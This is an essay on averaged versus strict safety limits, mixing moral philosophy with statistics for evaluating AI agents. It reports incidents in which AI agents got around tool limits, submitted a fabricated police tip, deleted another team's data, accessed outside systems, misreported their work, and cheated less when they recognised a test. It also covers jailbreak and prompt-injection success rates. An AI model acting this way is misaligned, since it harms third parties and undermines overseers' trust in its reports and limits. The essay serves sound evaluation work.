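Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) gave the aggregative view its classic statement, that from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. John Harsanyi gave the view a mathematical form in 1955. He proved that if each person, and society as a whole, ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A limit on expected total harm fits this view. Under it, crowding one shopkeeper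 for longer is acceptable if doing so spares ten others more harm in total than it causes her.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person can rationally accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets both. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were stages of a single life. The radiation rule closely follows the distinction between persons, since it averages within one worker's career and never across workers. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying his objection to a robot's safety limit extends it beyond its original purpose, but the argument has the same structure.

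Whether an average limit is acceptable here depends on whether we judge by people's prospects before the runs or by the results afterwards. The robot that always makes its bad delivery on the same street averages 24 points, and so does one that makes it on a random street each day. Before the runs, everyone faces the same prospect from the random robot, and each resident could accept it for the sake of cheap delivery. People on the unlucky street have no such reason to accept the other robot. Afterwards, both robots have crowded somebody for 150 seconds. People who judge by prospects can accept an average limit on the random robot without treating anyone as a means to the others' comfort, but those who judge by results will still want a cap.

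Robert Nozick's objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) goes further. Someone who cares about rights might try to minimise the total number of violations, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". That goal would permit violating one person's rights whenever doing so prevented more violations elsewhere. Instead of treating violations as a total to minimise, Nozick proposed that rights are *side constraints* that restrict what each of us may do.

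Strong violation and the rectified penalty in RePO both stop slack from cancelling a breach, but they still add breaches up. A policy that causes one new breach and prevents two of the same size therefore improves its score. In Nozick's terms, both minimise violations, and only a requirement on every run, such as an almost-sure limit, has the form of a side constraint.

Nozick acknowledged that risk is a problem for side constraints. Almost any action carries some chance of injuring somebody, so forbidding all such actions would rule out nearly everything, and permitting small chances requires deciding how small they must be. The drone in gusty wind raises the same problem, since it always has some chance of hitting the wall. Nozick also left open whether a constraint may be violated to avert a catastrophe.

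Defenders of aggregation reply that strict limits can cause more harm than they prevent. For example, a repair inside a nuclear plant might expose an experienced fitter to 30 mSv. If she has already had 80 in four years, the job would put her over the limit of 100. The plant could instead send two beginners, who work more slowly and would receive 20 each. Everyone would stay within the limit, but the total dose would rise from 30 to 40. Under the ICRP's assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, the expected number of cancers would also rise by a third. To address this, the ICRP adds the principle that employers should also keep both the doses and the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable.

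If a city allowed its delivery robots no breaches at all, the robots might stay in the depot and vans might deliver the parcels again. If the vans injured three pedestrians a year and the robots would have injured one, the rule would lead to two more injuries a year. Samuel Scheffler made the general point in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that if violations are so objectionable, it is hard to see why we should refuse to commit one when that would leave fewer of them overall. A defender of constraints can answer that the operator is responsible for what its own robots do, not for what other people's vans do.

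That answer seems weak for the vans. The same pedestrians walk the same pavements either way, and the robots lower the risk to each of them, so nobody bears a loss for somebody else's gain. The answer is much stronger if the robots' one injury a year always happens on the unlucky street. The aggregative reply therefore succeeds against strict limits mainly where the risk is evenly spread. It also needs a comparison of total harm with and without the limit, which an average cost inside the limit does not provide.

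### An agent that overspends

AI agents, which carry out tasks using software and websites, often work within a budget. Suppose a company allows its coding agent to spend an average of $10 per task on computing. If 60 out of 100 tasks cost $7 each and the other 40 cost $14 each, the average is $9.80, which is within the limit.

Savings on one task can legitimately offset overspending on another here. A dollar has the same value in every task, the fourteenth dollar spent on a task does no more harm than the first, and the company that keeps the savings also pays for the overruns and can top up the account. A strict cap would be worse, because if the agent had to stop at $10, the company would spend $400 on 40 unfinished tasks.

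Small changes to the case remove the justification for averaging. If the budget is memory on a shared server, harm is not proportional to the overrun, because a machine that can handle a slight overrun by one agent may crash when ten overrun together. If the agent works for several customers, savings on one customer's tasks do not reduce another's bill. And if outsiders can submit tasks, some may design them to run as long as possible.

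An agent can also exceed a budget by bypassing the mechanism that enforces it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool, and working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Even if the amounts were trivial, a hundred tasks under budget do not offset one evasion, because the operator relied on the limit to hold and unused budget on the others does not restore the limit.

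### The false tip in Philadelphia

Another of the four kinds of behaviour in Anthropic's report is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. The best-known case happened on July 18, 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form as though it might know something about a killing, and *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that it made up an eyewitness account.

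The police learned of this from Anthropic on October 7. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

Suppose the exercise covered 100,000 pages and the false tip scored 1,000 points, with zero for everything else. The average would be 0.01, which almost any limit would allow. Yet the case fails most of the conditions for offsetting. It isn't obvious how many correctly completed contact forms would make up for one false lead in a murder inquiry. The harm is not proportional to anything the tester counts, since a tip in a spam folder does almost none, while one that reaches a detective could waste days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person. When Claude reads a page and leaves it alone, the police gain nothing, so the slack in that run is only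 the absence of another harm. The families of murder victims took no part in the test and received nothing from it.

Reversibility is harder to judge. The tip was easy to undo because it went no further, but it sat in the records for 81 days before the police heard of it, and a tip that had gone through could have done harm by then. Only the last condition clearly holds, because Anthropic selected the pages at random and so nobody aimed Claude at the police. That would not be true of a released model, whose users choose the sites.

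How serious the breach was depends on whether the cost measures the result or the action. The run is close to harmless if scored by its result, but that is because of how the Philadelphia site handled tips. The same form on a less well-protected site might have reached an investigator. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. By that standard, the tip counts as a breach even though it didn't reach an investigator.

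Anthropic's two responses match the two sides of the ethical dispute. Fortune reports that it is changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", which lowers the expected number of incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. While access is off, the model can't send another false tip during those evaluations, whatever its tendencies.

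The aggregative reply applies to this restriction too. Tests on imitation websites may miss behaviour that appears only on real ones, and if a worse fault reached the public as a result, the strict rule would have increased total harm. Aircraft regulation suggests a form of strictness with fewer drawbacks. When the FAA cannot estimate the chance of a failure, as with some evacuation equipment, its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) accepts particular design features instead of a probability. For a web agent, the feature could be a separate check that must approve any form before it goes to a police force, a court or a hospital. Sending a false tip would then take two independent failures, one by the agent and one by the check, and the tester would no longer be relying on a stranger's spam filter to catch it.

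## What a passing score lets a user conclude

In the imagined test of 100,000 web pages, the false tip in Philadelphia produced an average of 0.01 points per page. The average would be the same if Claude had sent no tip but had made a thousand one-point slips, such as signing a stranger up for a newsletter. The difference would matter to the police, but the average alone doesn't show it. What a user can conclude from a pass depends on which aggregate was used and which runs went into it.

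### Which guarantees imply which

For one fixed limit d, and a tail containing the worst fraction α of episodes,

P(C ≤ d) = 1 ⇒ CVaR_α(C) ≤ d ⇒ E[C] ≤ d.

If no episode's total violation exceeds d, no average over episodes can exceed d either, so an almost-sure limit implies a CVaR limit. The average over the worst tenth of episodes is at least as high as the average over all episodes, so a limit on the worst tenth's average also limits the overall mean.

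A policy that meets an almost-sure limit also meets a CVaR limit of the same size, and a policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the average limit, but neither implication works in reverse. A policy with violations totaling 250 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest meets a CVaR limit of 25 on its worst tenth of episodes, but not an almost-sure limit of 25. The delivery robot meets the average limit with a mean of 24, but its worst fifth of episodes averages 80, so it would fail a CVaR limit of 25 on that fifth.

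Chance constraints do not fit into this chain. A CVaR limit implies a chance constraint, because if a share α or more of episodes were breaches, the worst fraction α would all be breaches and their mean cost would exceed d. But a chance constraint does not limit the mean. If the designer allows 5% of episodes to be breaches, a policy can have a cost of 1,000 in those episodes and zero in the rest, for a mean of 50. A limit on the mean also does little to limit the share of breaches. A policy with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean of 24.96, so it passes although almost every episode is a breach.

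### How large a cost an average permits

An average does limit how often very large costs can occur, as long as costs cannot be negative. Markov's inequality gives the limit for any positive threshold a:

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

Episodes whose cost C is at least a add at least a × P(C ≥ a) to the mean, and the other episodes add zero or more. With a mean of at most 25, up to 50% of episodes can reach a cost of 50, up to 10% can reach 250, and up to 2.5% can reach 1,000, the highest possible cost in Safety Gym. A policy with a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest has a mean of exactly 25, so a user can't lower the 10% limit without knowing more about the policy.

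Users can put a much tighter limit on the share of bad runs if they know the standard deviation as well as the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, on which Tangri and Calliess base their training method, the share of runs at least t above the mean is at most σ² / (σ² + t²), where σ is the standard deviation. For the delivery robot, with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 42, Markov's inequality allows up to 9.6% of runs to reach 250, but Cantelli's allows only 3.3%. Publishing the standard deviation next to the mean takes a tester almost no extra work.

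By Markov's inequality, the mean must be 1.25 or lower for a user to be sure, from the mean alone, that at most 5% of runs exceed 25.

For the signed costs of Safe RLHF, the inequality fails unless the scores have a minimum. If no reply can score below −L, adding L to every score makes them all non-negative, and the inequality becomes

P(C ≥ a) ≤ (E[C] + L) / (a + L).

The earlier figure of almost 75% harmful replies, for a minimum of −40 and a mean of −10, follows from this formula.

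### The same guarantees over a million runs

The table applies each guarantee to a million runs, using a limit of 25 for guarantees about cost. It assumes that the runs resemble those the guarantee covers and, except in the row about training, that the policy stays the same after testing.

| Guarantee | Over a million runs |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | The expected total is at most 25 million points. Up to 100,000 runs could cost 250 each. |
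| Chance constraint with 1% allowed | At most 10,000 runs are expected to cost more than 25, by any amount. |
| CVaR at most 25 for the worst 1% | The worst 10,000 runs average at most 25. Up to 1,000 of them could cost 250 each. |
| Almost-sure limit of 25 | No run costs more than 25, if the real environment matches the one in the proof. |
| Strong violation at most 10√K during training | At most 2,000 training episodes use a policy whose expected cost is 5 or more points over the limit. Single runs can be much worse. |
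| Attack success rate of 2% at 15 attempts | If attackers make 15 attempts on each of a million cases, they succeed on about 20,000. |

The actual number of breaches will vary around the expected number. If each run has exactly a 1% chance of a breach and the runs are independent, a million runs will usually contain between 9,800 and 10,200 breaches. If a faulty software update made every robot misjudge the same crossing, the runs would no longer be independent, and a bad month could have far more breaches.

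### Confidence in the average and the share of safe runs

People often confuse "with 95% confidence, the average is within the limit" with "95% of runs are within the limit".

Suppose the operator tests the robot on 10,000 independent deliveries and measures a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 42. The standard error is 42 / √10,000 = 0.42, so the upper 95% confidence bound is 24 + 1.645 × 0.42, or about 24.7. The operator can state with 95% confidence that the average is within the limit of 25. One delivery in ten still reaches 150. Testing another 30,000 deliveries would halve the standard error, but the share of breaches would stay at 10%.

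In the first statement, 95% is the confidence level of the test. If the robot's true average were above 25, a test of this kind would pass it at most about 5% of the time. In the second statement, 95% is the share of the robot's runs that stay within the limit. The second statement can be true when the first is false. For example, a policy that has no violations in 96% of runs and 1,000 in each of the other 4% stays within the limit in more than 95% of runs, but its average is 40.

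A tester needs 59 independent runs without a breach to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs are within the limit, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

### One scenario or all 25

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*) reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

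Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score about the same as an agent that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario, since both rates average to 4%. A company that wants the first kind of agent to tidy its shared storage should expect it to cheat every time if storage is the bad scenario, but may have little to worry about if storage is one of the other 24.

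The mean does not show which pattern applies to Fable 5.2. Finding out requires the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes for free, according to Faisal. For Opus 5.5, the reported confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% offers a weak clue. If all the cheating came from one scenario, resampling the 25 scenarios with replacement would produce a 95% interval of 0% to 12%. The reported interval is narrower, so the cheating probably occurred in several scenarios, provided that Gray Swan calculated the interval this way.

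On a different benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating was clearly concentrated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an average cheating rate of about 10%, with rates near zero in almost every environment and a substantial number of cheating runs in only two. At first peralice suspected that the automatic graders were raising false alarms, because the model's accounts of its work in those runs sounded honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in those accounts differed from the numbers in the model's code, and the differences affected what the solutions did.

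A low mean can also hide a much more serious result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. If this test were one of 25 scenarios and the other 24 were clean, the mean would be 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating score, which is the lowest on Gray Swan's tracker.

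A success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or attackers. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, people tried to make AI models misbehave, and 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. But 26% of the participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. Participants made about 1,260 attempts each on average. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded. Instead, about three quarters of participants never did, and the rest averaged about 133 successes each. A developer worried about skilled attackers learns more from these per-participant figures than from the 2.8%.

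### Differences between uses and kinds of harm

A user who knows which group their own runs will belong to can ignore the overall mean. For example, no prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts on a coding surface. On a graphical surface, where the model operates a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Averaging the two surfaces equally would give 8.9% and 39.3%, which are far too high for a company that uses the model only for coding and far too low for one that lets it operate desktops.

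The risk was uneven even on the graphical surface. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded in each. The 78.6% rate matches 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later computer-use test of Opus 5, so all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios.

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives the largest breakdown by kind of harm. It tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. For every request, each model faced both an automated search that keeps rewording the request and a single persuasive rewording. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, confirmed by at least four of five judge models.

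| Kind of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Discrimination, harassment and hate | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Crime and fraud | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Misinformation and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent and offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
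| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Harmful advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Attacks succeeded most often overall against Fable 5.1, but attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded about eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5.1. A company that mainly fears help with hacking would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from the totals. The totals also depend on the mix of requests, which would be different in a real service. Harmful advice and manipulation account for about a fifth of the 7,826 requests, and intellectual property for about 4%.

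The rates for the ten categories are averages too. Franco divides the categories into 55 subcategories, and on requests about psychological manipulation the rate for Fable 5.1 was 45.6%, more than five times its overall rate. Fable 5, the most resistant model overall at 2.7%, had a rate of 21.7% on misinformation. The worst of 55 subcategories will always look somewhat worse than it is, because testers pick it for its high measured rate, which is partly due to chance. But chance can't explain a rate of 45.6%. Even in the smallest subcategory, which has 28 requests and so 56 attempts, a model with a true rate of 8% would have a negligible chance of reaching it.

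The choice of denominator changes the comparison again. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew a reply, the automated search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage under that attack came from not answering. An operator who wants to prevent harm can count a missing reply as a success, but the rate among replies is more relevant to an operator who plans to make the model answer more often.

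Franco warns that the exact size of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the other two models is uncertain, because Fable 5.1 was tested with a newer attacking model. This does not affect the differences within each model.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose a tester makes n independent runs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

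(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7.

| Claim with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

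A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would need 164 years to complete three million. A fleet of 100 robots could do it in 600 days, if none of them failed and nobody changed the software. To show a catastrophe rate of one in a billion per flight hour, an aircraft type would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore calculate such rates from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure, and the result is only as reliable as their assumptions about how parts fail together.

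Most published tests support much weaker claims. Sauté aims for an almost-sure limit, but zero breaches in the 100 test episodes for each policy is compatible with a breach rate of up to 3%. In one coding scenario, 200 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

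A clean test also bounds the average cost, but only if the cost per episode has a known maximum. A policy that incurs a cost of 250,000 in one episode out of 10,000 and none in the others has a true average of 25, yet a test of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of recording no cost at all. In Safety Gym, where an episode costs at most 1,000, a thousand clean episodes put an upper bound of 0.3% on the breach rate and therefore about 3 points on the average.

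**Repeats of one scenario.** The rule of three assumes independent runs. Two runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, so the second adds less information than a run of a new scenario would. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario and each scenario has m runs, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 25 scenarios, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 125 runs are worth about 42. Increasing the repeats to 200 per scenario gives 5,000 runs, worth about 50. The tester has done 40 times as much work for almost nothing.

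In the extreme case, where an agent either always cheats in a given scenario or never does, 25 clean scenarios are still compatible with constant cheating in up to 11% of all scenarios, however often the tester repeats each one. That figure also assumes the tester drew the 25 at random from the tasks the user will face, which benchmark designers seldom do. The 43 runs with Mythos 5 give a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% for one test, but they do not give the rate for any other task.

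More test runs do not help if the system behaves differently in use. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. In a quick experiment on one environment, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, but if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its test score can make it look safer than it will be in use.

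A run counts as clean when the monitor reports nothing, even if the monitor missed a failure. If the monitor catches only half of all failures, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 6/n, and claiming a failure rate below one in a million takes six million clean runs. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to count cheating in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

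Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a case. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan left out some transcripts that also involved internet access, and one of those contained a fourth case. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four and no others as severe.

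Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that isn't the risk of any particular use. Anthropic deliberately searched a broad set of transcripts, many from work unrelated to cybersecurity. All four cases happened in tests built by one partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. To estimate the risk in such a test, a user would have to divide the four cases by the number of tests with the same fault.

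### The worst case found so far

The highest cost observed in a test is a lower bound on the highest cost the system can produce. Adding runs can raise the observed maximum but never lower it. Suppose a test has n runs and one more follows. If all n + 1 runs are drawn independently from the same distribution and no two have the same cost, each is equally likely to have the highest cost. The next run therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the observed maximum, or about 9% after ten deliveries.

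By the rule of three, a tester who has observed 299 independent runs can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of future runs will have a higher cost than any of those observed. This does not limit how much higher the cost could be. Jones and colleagues estimate that by extending the trend of the worst scores, but their forecasts can be wrong by a large factor.

When testers actively search for failures, even the 1% figure no longer follows, because their runs are not a random sample of what attackers will do. The result also depends on the testers' skill. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the four incidents. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured task that the model can't solve within the rules.

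### What a report should state

A user can check most of these points from six entries. Suppose the operator makes 3,000 deliveries, 300 on each of ten streets. Each delivery incurs 10 points on nine of the streets and 150 on the tenth, Mill Street.

| Entry | The robot's report | What the user can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One delivery, with a point for each second of crowding | Whether the score counts attempts, scenarios or people |
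| Limit | 25 points | Whether two systems faced the same standard |
| Aggregate | Mean of 24 over all deliveries: pass | Which runs could offset which |
| Breach share | 10% of deliveries cost more than 25 | How often a run goes over |
| Worst group | Mill Street: every delivery cost 150 | Whether the harm falls on the user's own street or task |
| Number of runs | 3,000 deliveries on ten streets | How rare a failure the test could have missed |

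The last entry needs both the number of deliveries and the number of streets, because 3,000 deliveries on ten streets are weak evidence about an eleventh street. The tester should also choose the groups before the test. Otherwise, dividing the results finely enough will produce a group that looks terrible by chance, and a different grouping could hide the results for Mill Street.
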